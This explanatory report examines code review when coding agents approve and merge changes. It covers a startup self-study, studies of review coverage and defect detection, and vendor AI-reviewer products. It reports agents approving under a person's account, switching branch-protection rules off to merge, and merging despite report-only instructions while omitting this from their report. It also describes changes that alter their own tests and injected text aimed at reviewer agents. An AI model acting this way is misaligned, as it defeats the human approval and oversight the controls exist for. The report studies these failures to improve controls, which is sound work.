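The billing fix would pass because the tests succeeded on version 91d0 at 11:18, Engineer B's account approved the same version at 11:40, and the merge followed at 11:41. The fix would fail if Engineer B had approved only the earlier version 7c1e, or if the tests on 91d0 had finished at 11:42, even if they had succeeded. The exercise took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough for a company to repeat it every night.

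Leaving out the library bot, the results were:

| Period | Merges | Properly gated |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and 264 merges had no approval from anyone other than the author. In the transition period, the team worked under the rule but switched it off for particular merges. From 3 October the rule stayed on, and every merge into main passed the test.

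### The 71 approvals

Manji then checked who had submitted the approvals by searching his saved transcripts for approval commands and matching each one to its event on GitHub.

| Pull request opened from | Valid approval from | Merges into main since 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's account | An engineer's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | An engineer's account | 7 |
| An engineer's account, with an agent's marker | Manji's account only, submitted by an agent session | 57 |
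| An engineer's account, without a marker | Manji's account only, submitted by an agent session | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27% of the 263. In 57 of those merges, an agent had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record shows one colleague approving another's work. Since 28 September, Manji's account had approved 86 pull requests from the engineers, and a session had submitted every approval. Most of these approvals went through a script that approved a pull request only if all its checks had passed on the latest commit.

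For some of those 71 changes, Manji had made the decision himself and a session passed it on. For others, he left the decision to a session that he had told to review the change critically. He kept no record of which were which, and the transcripts show that a session issued the command but not whether he had read the code. The number of changes that a second person never considered could be anything from zero to 71, and nobody can now work it out. That is a serious failure in a control meant to show that a second person agreed.

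Manji could not rule out the same problem in the other 192 merges, because he had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer told him that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to post it. By that account a person made the decision, but GitHub's record would look the same if no person had.

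This is a self-study of one three-person startup, and the strictly enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and managed both engineers he surveyed. Claude helped him analyse the data and write the paper. He can't release the transcripts because of client confidentiality, so outsiders can't check the figure of 71. No auditor has assessed the evidence.

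I still trust the main counts, because they come from saved records and don't make their author look good. When Manji checked a random sample of 30 matches by hand, 29 were right, and the other was an agent's merge that he had matched to the wrong agent command. The study can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. An opinion piece in IT Brief UK describes the same confusion at regulated companies whose agents work under shared tokens, but it is based on one writer's experience and includes no counts.

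### Executing a merge and deciding on it

The same gap affects research on public repositories. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools, most from mid-2025, to find out who had started and who had merged each one. Automated accounts made only 54 merges, 0.24% of the total. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the software was probably just completing a merge that a person had already accepted.

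The other 21 have no recorded review. The log shows the same event whether an agent decided to merge or a person set up a rule weeks earlier to merge anything that passed its tests. Chung and Hassan conclude that the log shows who carried out a merge but not who decided on it. They treat 21 as an upper limit on the number of merges that agents decided on themselves.

The Bashi AI study suggests that this limit holds only for merges through automated accounts. Chung and Hassan classified an account as an agent's if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "bot" or "claude", so an agent using a person's login would normally count as a person. From 28 September, Manji's account made 317 of Bashi AI's 332 merges, excluding the library bot's. Sessions issued the command for 262 of those and had set up an automatic merge for 24 more. Chung and Hassan's method would almost certainly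 count all 317 as a person's. Their finding that merge authority remains almost entirely human may well be correct for the repositories they studied, but account names can't establish it.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same account seems to have submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of human ones. The agent figure doesn't show whether a person or an agent did the merging. Some account holders presumably read the agent's work before merging it, but in other cases an agent may have both submitted and merged the change.

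An agent can safely execute a merge if a person's decision is recorded separately. PyTorch, an open-source machine learning project, has an agent called *mergedog* (2026) that takes a pull request a person has approved and does the tedious work of merging it, such as starting the tests, fixing failures and updating the branch. Its design rule is that language models should touch only code that a person has read. Before each round of work, mergedog checks that somebody explicitly approved the latest commit, or that mergedog wrote it.

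An auditor can therefore find the human decision in the approval and the agent's later work in commits under its name. The weak point is that mergedog trusts its own commits, so that check alone would not stop it from merging a fix that it wrote after the approval and that nobody had read.

### Agents that could change the rules

Manji's account also had permission to administer branch protection, and agents used that permission in his sessions. Every rule change he found in the transcripts was made in an agent session, but the transcripts would not show changes made through GitHub's website.

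On 25 September a session extended the approval rule to administrators at 12:59. Another session lifted the rule at 14:03, merged nine pull requests with its helpers, and restored the rule at 16:19. On 29 September a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, during a recorded security emergency, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it straight afterwards. During the transition period, 17 merges into main or production lacked the evidence that the company's policy required. Thirteen received an approval after the merge and four never did.

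An auditor who checked the settings now would find nothing wrong, because GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules. Bashi AI's plan did not include programmatic access to GitHub's audit log. Manji had to reconstruct the history from the transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days, and from a change log that agents had helped write. A copy of each rule change on a machine the agents couldn't reach would have been much better evidence.

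That change log contained at least four entries that were false when they were written. On 1 October, while the approval rule was off, the merge script was the only remaining safeguard. It read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required check on the latest commit. It merged four pull requests, and the log recorded them as having passed. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the new code may have been fine.

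**Unprotected branches.** On 14 October the agents had a redesign ready as a chain of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. An engineer's account had approved all eight. One session then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, starting at the top and merging each into the branch below it. Each merge added a commit to the next pull request down, so the session merged six of the seven on approvals of an older version. Tests on the six updated versions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

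Nothing blocked the seven intermediate merges because the company had designed its rules to cover only main and production. The rules worked when the combined change of 1,325 lines reached main. GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer's account approved the new version, and the tests passed before the merge. But the history attributes all seven earlier merges to the technical lead, and it can't show whether anyone read the combined change as closely as the eight separate reviews suggest.

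Written instructions didn't reliably stop the agents either. On 19 August a research session had explicit instructions to report back without acting on anything. It merged two pull requests anyway, and opened a new one to replace another. The team learned of it from a routine query, since the agent's report left it out. Mistakes like this led to standing corrections for later sessions. Manji counted 45 written between 21 September and 8 October. A technical control fully backed 3 of them and partly backed 7. The other 35 existed only as text, which a session would see only if somebody gave it the file. (A model helped with this classification, and no second person checked it.)

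Shared logins, unenforced policies and badly written scripts existed before coding agents. Manji thinks agents changed how often the team ran into these weaknesses.

### What a SOC 2 auditor would see

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls for the benefit of its customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria in its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Under criterion CC8.1, a company should authorise, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to software, infrastructure, data and procedures in a way that meets its objectives.

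The AICPA adds "points of focus" that describe what this usually involves. Under them, a company should authorise a change before developing it, test and approve it before putting it into use, and have a process for urgent changes. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that a revision that year updated these points but not the criteria, and that a company need not meet every point.

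CC8.1 doesn't mention a second person. Wolf & Company tells clients in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* that the 2022 revision stresses separation of duties, so that nobody approves or tests their own work. EY's summary lists only two additions on change management, one about software patches and one about resilience. Manji reads the criterion as leaving the choice of control to the company, which fits the wording. Bashi AI chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence.

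That choice makes the record misleading. Manji expects an auditor to test changes that reached production, and 43 of the 71 had done so by 16 October. For any of them, the auditor would find an engineer's pull request, an approval of the correct version from the technical lead's account and a test that passed before the merge. Each entry is accurate, but the auditor would naturally infer that two people had agreed to the change, and nobody can confirm that they did.

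A company could in principle openly describe agent approval as its control and let the auditor judge whether that is good enough. Manji makes a similar proposal, in which the system description discloses approvals submitted by agents and a separate record shows that a person with authority took responsibility for each decision. No auditor has tested this proposal.

An auditor would view the other incidents differently. Most of the 17 ungated merges happened under a recorded emergency, and an auditor would treat late approval under an emergency procedure as a different finding from no approval. The seven rapid merges would probably not be in the auditor's sample, since they went into working branches. But an account that can approve, merge and change the rules lets its holder override the whole process, and an auditor would consider that a weakness even if no agent had ever done so.

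### Giving agents their own identities

The most direct remedy is to stop agents from using people's accounts. A company can register a GitHub App, an identity meant for software, and have its agents work through that. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* already recommends this to teams, but to avoid GitHub's limit on requests, which tools sharing a person's login quickly reach. Manji cites an open-source project that moved its agent to a separate App in October 2026 after finding the same problem with approvals.

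A separate identity shows which actions are the agent's, but the agent's approvals may still count, because GitHub's permission to open pull requests also covers approving them. Manji therefore recommends requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as owners. An agent could still review and comment, and could merge a pull request once a person had approved it. Agents must also lose access to the owners' logins, because an agent running on an engineer's laptop may be able to use the engineer's saved GitHub credentials, and its separate identity would then achieve very little.

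Manji also wants to let only people change the protection settings, and to have each review and merge carry the identifier of the session that submitted it. The identifier would help an auditor find the right transcript, but an agent could write a false one, or add "approved by Manji" to a change he had never seen. A record of a person's decision is independent evidence only if it arrives through a channel the agent can't use. In the billing example, Engineer B could approve from a phone that holds the only login for that account.

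The team also has to agree on what an approval means. On 16 October an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both pull requests before anyone fixed the figure. A condition belongs in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

Bashi AI has tested almost none of this. Of the eight items on Manji's checklist, the team had adopted only one during the study, the rule that merge tools must read the required check on the latest commit. It had run the gate test once, for the paper. Manji also suggests requiring approval from someone other than the last account to push, but he hasn't tested whether GitHub would count the merge script's routine branch updates as pushes for that rule. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using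 his account. He planned to give them their own identity and to require human approval, both before the auditor tested the controls.

Those approvals will take people's time. In the 15 working days from 28 September to 16 October, sessions approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests through Manji's account. If he had reviewed them all himself, he would have read nearly six a day.

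## What people catch when they review agents' pull requests

Even if Manji had read all 86 of the engineers' pull requests, GitHub's record would not show how carefully he had read them or what he had missed. Studies of code review measure coverage, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed at all; depth, how closely the person read them; and detection, the share of defects the person found. In the billing example, Engineer B's approval counts towards coverage, and the question about refunds is a sign of depth. If the new code mishandles refunds, that defect counts as detected only if Engineer B finds it.

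Most published figures measure coverage, which researchers can count from GitHub's records. Detection is much harder to measure because someone has to know where the defects are.

### Whether anyone reviewed the change

On popular public repositories, one person usually handles an agent's pull request alone. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) classified 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one developer both reviewed the agent's work and added commits to it. In another 9.8%, one developer reviewed the work without changing it.

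Agents' pull requests were merged at similar rates whether one person or several reviewed them. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida gives merge rates of 81.2% with a single reviewer and 80.3% with several. These rates don't show that second reviewers are useless, because single reviewers mostly handled new features, groups mostly handled fixes, and the study didn't measure reverts or later bug fixes.

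Calling these pull requests "reviewed" is also generous. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.38% of 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, the public collection that Raida and Hou also used. The two papers probably differ because Raida and Hou count whoever merged or closed a pull request as its reviewer. Some of the commits attributed to the developer may also be the agent's, made under its user's name.

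Only 16% of the pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied show any human involvement in the review. But in repositories with both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore seems to reflect the repositories where agents work, and not a special leniency towards agents. (Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they miss silent approvals of both kinds.)

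*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 224 organisations with AI projects, the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few people who submit a lot of AI-written code could produce that pattern.

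Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found a large gap in outside review between people's and agents' pull requests. They studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, 2,574 by people and the rest by agents. Among contributors without write access, 82.7% of people's pull requests received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. After adjusting for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the popularity of the repository, they estimated that the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. In odds, 82.7% is about 4.8 to 1 and 63.6% is about 1.7 to 1, so odds nearly two-thirds lower correspond to a review rate 19 points lower.

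This comparison does not control for repository, so part of the gap may come from agents working in projects that review less. If an agent's account counts as an outsider even when a maintainer assigned the task, some of the gap may also come from maintainers merging work they requested themselves.

Soualhi and Suleiman also asked whether an agent's change gets more attention when it touches deployment files, which control how a project builds, tests and releases its software. Changes to both kinds of file tend to be larger, so they matched pull requests as follows:

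1. Take a merged pull request in which an agent changed both application code and deployment files.
2. Find others by the same agent that changed application code but no deployment files, in the same kind of component and a similar programming language. Either both must include tests or neither.
3. Choose the one with the closest number of application files, and don't use it again.
4. If none is close enough in size, leave the pull request out.

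They did this in AIDev and in a smaller collection, MOSAIC-3M. In MOSAIC-3M, they also matched people's pull requests with each other. The table gives the share of pull requests that merged without a review or comment from anyone but the author.

| Author and collection | Matched pairs | Application code only | Application and deployment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
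| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Agents' changes to deployment files received slightly more review than their changes to application files in AIDev and less in MOSAIC-3M, though the MOSAIC-3M difference could be due to chance. In both collections, roughly half of the agents' changes to application and deployment files were merged without a recorded comment from anyone else, compared with a fifth of people's changes.

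The matching left out about three in ten of the agents' pull requests, mainly very large ones. AIDev also lacks the file lists for 5,004 of the 5,295 Claude Code pull requests from those two months, because GitHub doesn't supply them for very large changes. The AIDev figures therefore provide almost no evidence about Claude Code. By March 2026 the lists were missing for 66% of the pull requests in the collection, so the study only covers the period up to mid-2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

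AIDev also doesn't record whether a branch required approval, so many of these unreviewed merges may not have broken any rule. Chung and Hassan explain that researchers can't look up a branch's protection rules afterwards because GitHub shows them only to accounts with administrative access.

### How closely reviewers read

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work.

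The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for close reading, and to have approved the extra pull requests without it.

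Comments are an imperfect measure of how carefully people read pull requests. A reviewer may read the code closely and approve it without commenting. A comment may say only "looks good", or an agent may have drafted it, as at Bashi AI. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. An instruction such as "Fix the failing test" doesn't show that the person had read the code, though some of these instructions must have come from reviewers who had.

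Other studies disagree about how closely people review agents' pull requests. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. The extra rounds could come from closer reading or worse code. *Comprehension Audits* found that comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. This suggests overstretched reviewers more than carelessness about agents' work in particular.

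### Whether they found the defect

A scanner can give a rough idea of what reviewers let through. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related agent pull requests from AIDev. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each repository before and after the change. The agent's change led to at least one new warning in 104 of the 675 (15.4%), even though many of these changes were meant to improve security.

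Projects merged 52.4% of the 675 pull requests, including, according to Rabbi and colleagues, many of the flawed ones. The merge rate doesn't measure how often reviewers noticed flaws. More than a third of the scanner's warnings were about text-matching patterns that could run very slowly, and a reviewer may have noticed one and reasonably judged it harmless. The scanner will also have missed flaws it had no rule for.

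*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same collection, nearly twice as many, so the results depend a good deal on the definition. Projects merged these less often than agents' other pull requests and took longer over them. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny, but a pull request can wait for days without anyone looking at it. Rejection was associated more with complexity and wordiness than with security topics, so reviewers may have been reacting to how hard a change was to read.

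Measuring detection properly requires planting defects, as *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did in an experiment by the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong and failed the supplied tests in two, and wrong but passed them in the other two. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

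They fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the tests didn't reveal (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced where each attempt broke down:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
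| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without following this route.)

Nearly everyone checked something, but often not the right thing. In one billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Engineer B asked about refunds, which is the kind of question that catches this error.

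Participants fixed the billing defect 75% of the time but the hardest one only 8% of the time, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Attempts that ended in a fix took 10.8 minutes on average, and the others took 5.8. People also spent a larger share of the successful attempts not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Self-described advanced programmers fixed defects 57% of the time and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

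The tasks were small and nothing depended on them, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason. The participants had also directed the agent themselves, so they were more like Engineer A than Engineer B. The experiment had no human-written code for comparison, so it can't show that agents' mistakes are harder to spot than people's.

### When the change alters its own test

One participant said of running the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Relying on tests this way is safe only if the change under review can't affect them. Suppose the agent's rounding fix breaks refunds, and the same pull request edits the workflow file so that the refund tests no longer run. GitHub would still show the required check as passed, because the remaining tests passed.

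Soualhi and Suleiman call this a "circular verification failure" because the change has altered the check meant to test it. They argue that a pass then gives no independent assurance. That claim is too strong if other checks run from files the change didn't touch, but a reviewer must read the change to the altered check before relying on it.

About 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests in the study changed both application and deployment files, and more than 70% of those touched the files that control building, testing and release. Such changes typically merged in about half an hour when they had no outside review. The study didn't examine whether any of these edits weakened a test, so it shows that harm was possible but not how often it occurred.

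An attacker can also use a changed workflow to steal credentials from the project's build machine, an attack that security specialists call poisoned pipeline execution. Denying the agent permission to edit workflow files, as the three-engineer configuration does, removes much of this risk. A company can also run the decisive tests from a separate repository that the agent can't change.

### Is light review good enough?

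In Soualhi and Suleiman's data, between 18% and 25% of agents' pull requests changed only things like documentation, tests or lockfiles (lists of the exact versions of the outside software a project uses). Light review is sensible for much of this work, such as a corrected spelling mistake, and leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

Data from the company that He and colleagues studied also provide some support for lighter review. As human review decreased, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and a refund error could go unnoticed for months.

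Deciding which changes are low-risk is hard. A company that judged risk by file type might merge every change that touched only tests or lockfiles without review. An agent could then delete the refund test in one pull request and break refunds in the next, or edit a lockfile to switch the project to a malicious version of a library.

Reviewers' instincts don't seem to be a good guide either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that among developers working with AI, those with little ownership of the code got their contributions approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, when one would, if anything, expect the opposite.

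*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests, and only one proposed abolishing both pull requests and human review. Ranking changes by risk was a recurring proposal. This makes most sense when the company writes the criteria beforehand and bases them on what a change could affect, so that reviewers don't guess the risk from how tidy the diff looks.

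### Which remedies have evidence

None of these studies introduced a remedy and measured whether reviewers then found more defects, so the evidence is indirect.

The most common advice is to keep changes small. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research showing that projects merge larger agent changes less often, but merge rates don't measure how many defects reviewers catch. Small changes are surely easier to read, but participants in the experiment failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects even though each task involved a single function.

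Soualhi and Suleiman recommend assigning code owners to workflow and deployment files, requiring human approval for changes to them, and not allowing automatic merging. They didn't test this. The rule should improve review coverage of the files where a mistake is most dangerous, because GitHub can enforce the approval, though it can't make the owner read closely.

Testing against data from outside the repository has somewhat better support. In the experiment, participants fixed 26 of 35 defects when they had produced evidence that exposed the problem, and 2 of 36 when they hadn't. Better programmers may be better at producing evidence, so this doesn't prove that giving it to a reviewer would work as well, but it takes little effort to try. The billing company could run the proposed code on last month's invoices, which its accountants have already checked, and show Engineer B every total that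 changed. The rounding fix should change some totals by about a cent, so a customer whose refund had disappeared would stand out. The company should keep the expected totals where the agent can't edit them.

Telling reviewers what they missed may help too. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, they fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Every participant got feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

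Any such alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the result holds, an occasional reminder would do little to help a reviewer who sees six pull requests a day, most of them fine.

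## AI reviewers and merging at volumes people cannot read

Reminders and better test data may help a reviewer who sees six pull requests a day, but they would make little difference at Anthropic's volume. Anthropic merged more than 30,000 changes a day into its main repository in September 2026, according to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026). At five minutes per change, reading them all would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people working full time.

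When a team has more changes than people can read, it can add AI reviewers and decide how much power to give them, or it can do its main check after the merge.

| Arrangement | What can stop a bad change | Separation of duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI comments only | A person's refusal or a failed test | Unchanged, since a second person still approves |
| AI may block | The same, plus the AI's refusal | Unchanged, with an extra check |
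| AI approval counts | The AI's refusal or a failed test; a person's refusal only where the rules require a person | Depends on how independent the AI reviewer is of the author |
| Merge first, test before deployment | A failed test on the combined code | Depends on who controls the tests and the deployment |

### Comments and vetoes

Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026 as a service that only comments on pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest. It says approval is "still a human call". The findings don't block a merge by default, but a team can change that. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* explains that the service publishes machine-readable counts of findings at each severity, so an engineer can set up a check that fails on serious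 findings.

An AI reviewer can also compare a change with documents that a person reading the diff would probably not have open. In Anthropic's example, a pull request adds a panel to an insurer's website that fetches data every time it redraws. The older system behind the website accepts only 50 requests a second, so the project's written plan calls for caching, and the AI reviewer objects because the panel does not follow the plan.

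Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it started using the service. These figures don't show how many of the comments were correct or how many defects the reviews missed.

OpenAI puts every engineer's pull request through an AI security review that can block the merge without a person's involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a short summary of a news article. The summary also repeats a claim that OpenAI's review models are "superhuman", but the word means little without detection and false-alarm rates.

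Letting an AI reviewer veto changes doesn't weaken separation of duties, because the AI can stop a change but can't get one merged. If the AI misses a flaw, the human reviewer may still find it, unless people read less carefully because an AI has already checked the code.

False alarms are the main drawback of letting an AI reviewer block changes. Suppose 300 of 30,000 daily changes are faulty, and the AI catches 80% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the sound ones. It would block 240 faulty changes and 297 sound ones, and let 60 faulty ones through. Someone must be able to overrule the AI on the 297 sound changes. If the agents that wrote the changes can overrule it, the veto provides very little protection, so a company should name the people who may do so and log their reasons.

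### Approvals that count

Since 1 September 2026, administrators on GitHub have been able to let an approval from Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer, count towards the number of approvals a branch requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this as a public preview that is off by default. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready, but this doesn't affect whether it can be merged unless an administrator has turned approvals on. Administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths.

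GitHub says that new commits cancel Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's". But GitHub cancels a person's approval only if the repository is set to dismiss stale approvals, so turning that setting on would be safer than assuming that Copilot's approvals lapse without it.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. GitHub announced no exception for approvals of Copilot's own work. Suppose a repository requires one approval, and Engineer A asks Copilot cloud agent to fix the rounding error. Engineer A's approval wouldn't count, but Copilot code review's might, and Engineer A could then merge code that nobody had read.

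Other vendors' AI reviewers can also give required approvals. CodeAnt's *Auto approve PR* says that its AI approval counts as one of the approvals a branch requires. Anthropic says that separation of duties "holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval" and, like Manji, recommends a rule requiring approval from code owners who are all people.

Anthropic nevertheless sells a product that can approve changes, Claude Ship, which it launched in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three agents. Code Review posts findings. PR Steward, in beta, fixes failing tests, merge conflicts and problems that reviewers have raised, and after each push it explains what it changed and how to undo it, but it can't approve or merge changes. Claude Approvals, also in beta, can approve a change if the team's policy allows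 it, and the policy can require a person to approve other changes.

The team keeps the policy in a file in the repository and can describe categories of change in ordinary language. Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that Anthropic's own system may require no human approval for changes to written instructions, one for ordinary product changes and two for the riskiest. A policy can also count the author as an approver. If only one approval is required, it may then come from the engineer who asked for the change, with no second person agreeing to it. An auditor would have to read the policy to know whether it allows this. The team should let only people approve changes to the policy file.

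Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals reports the decisions it would have made. This trial measures how often Claude agrees with the team's reviewers, who miss many defects themselves. A team would learn more by adding known defects to the trial and counting how many Claude would have approved.

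Anthropic says that merged pull requests on the team that builds Claude Code more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. Claude's review is only one part of the team's process, so the figures can't show how much it contributed.

In *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web hosting company Vercel describes an agent that reviews and merges that share of more than 400 pull requests a week. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Vercel calls the arrangement safe, but faster merging isn't evidence of that.

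### A shared model, context or operator

A single accident, deception or breach of trust can make two AI agents fail together, even if they have separate accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder's second key was meant to guard against these three dangers.

When the same model writes and reviews code, it may miss the same problem twice. For example, a model that doesn't realise refunds need special handling when it writes the code may not realise it during review either. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) acknowledges this risk when the agents writing and reviewing the code belong to the same model family. He suggests using specialised models for security review and, more broadly, requiring agreement from several independent agents, perhaps based on different models.

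The benefit of extra reviewers depends heavily on whether they miss the same defects. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of defects. In the middle column below, the reviewers' misses are independent. In the last column, all the reviewers miss the same 10% of defects, and each misses one in nine of the rest by chance.

| Reviewers | Defects all of them miss, if independent | Defects all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
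|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

If all the reviewers share a blind spot that hides 10% of problems, even a hundred of them would miss that 10%. Different models should have fewer blind spots in common, but they may have learned from much of the same code, so a company shouldn't assume their errors are independent without testing.

When the author and reviewer agents share context, one deception can reach both. If both read the bug report with the planted sentence about a hidden discount, the reviewer may conclude that the discount belongs in the code. An attacker can also address the reviewer directly through a code comment or variable name. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem and that human reviewers don't have it.

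An honest misunderstanding can spread in the same way. If the author agent writes in the description that refunds are out of scope, a reviewer that reads it may not test them. It would help to give the reviewer the engineer's original request and the written plan, and to hold back the author agent's explanation until the reviewer has reached its own verdict.

An operator who directs both the author agent and the reviewer agent can misuse them by writing the review instructions, choosing the model and asking again after a refusal. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a certain faulty change one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An author agent that keeps making small edits and requesting another review could also get a faulty change approved without anyone intending it. The log should therefore keep every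 refusal as well as the final approval, and record the reviewer's model version, its instructions and the commit it read for each review.

### Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day

Anthropic made roughly 2,500 merges a day in May 2026, and that number grew about twelvefold in four months. Anthropic says source control was its biggest development bottleneck in that period. Seven engineers built a Git replacement called Scion and moved the company's main repository to it within five months.

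The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* that Anthropic merges thousands of changes in parallel and found that a merge queue, which has to lock the whole repository, no longer worked.

If the tests take ten minutes, a merge queue receiving 30,000 changes a day has about 208 under test at any moment. The queue tests each change on top of those ahead of it, so when one fails, it has to retest all the changes behind it. Even if only 1% of changes fail, the chance that 208 in a row pass is 0.99²⁰⁸, or about 12%.

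Anthropic therefore focuses on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment, and Claude fixes the conflicts that result. Scion also controls access to individual directories, so a company with a similar system could let its invoice agent write only to the billing directory. The review tool can distinguish a change to comments from a change to sensitive logic.

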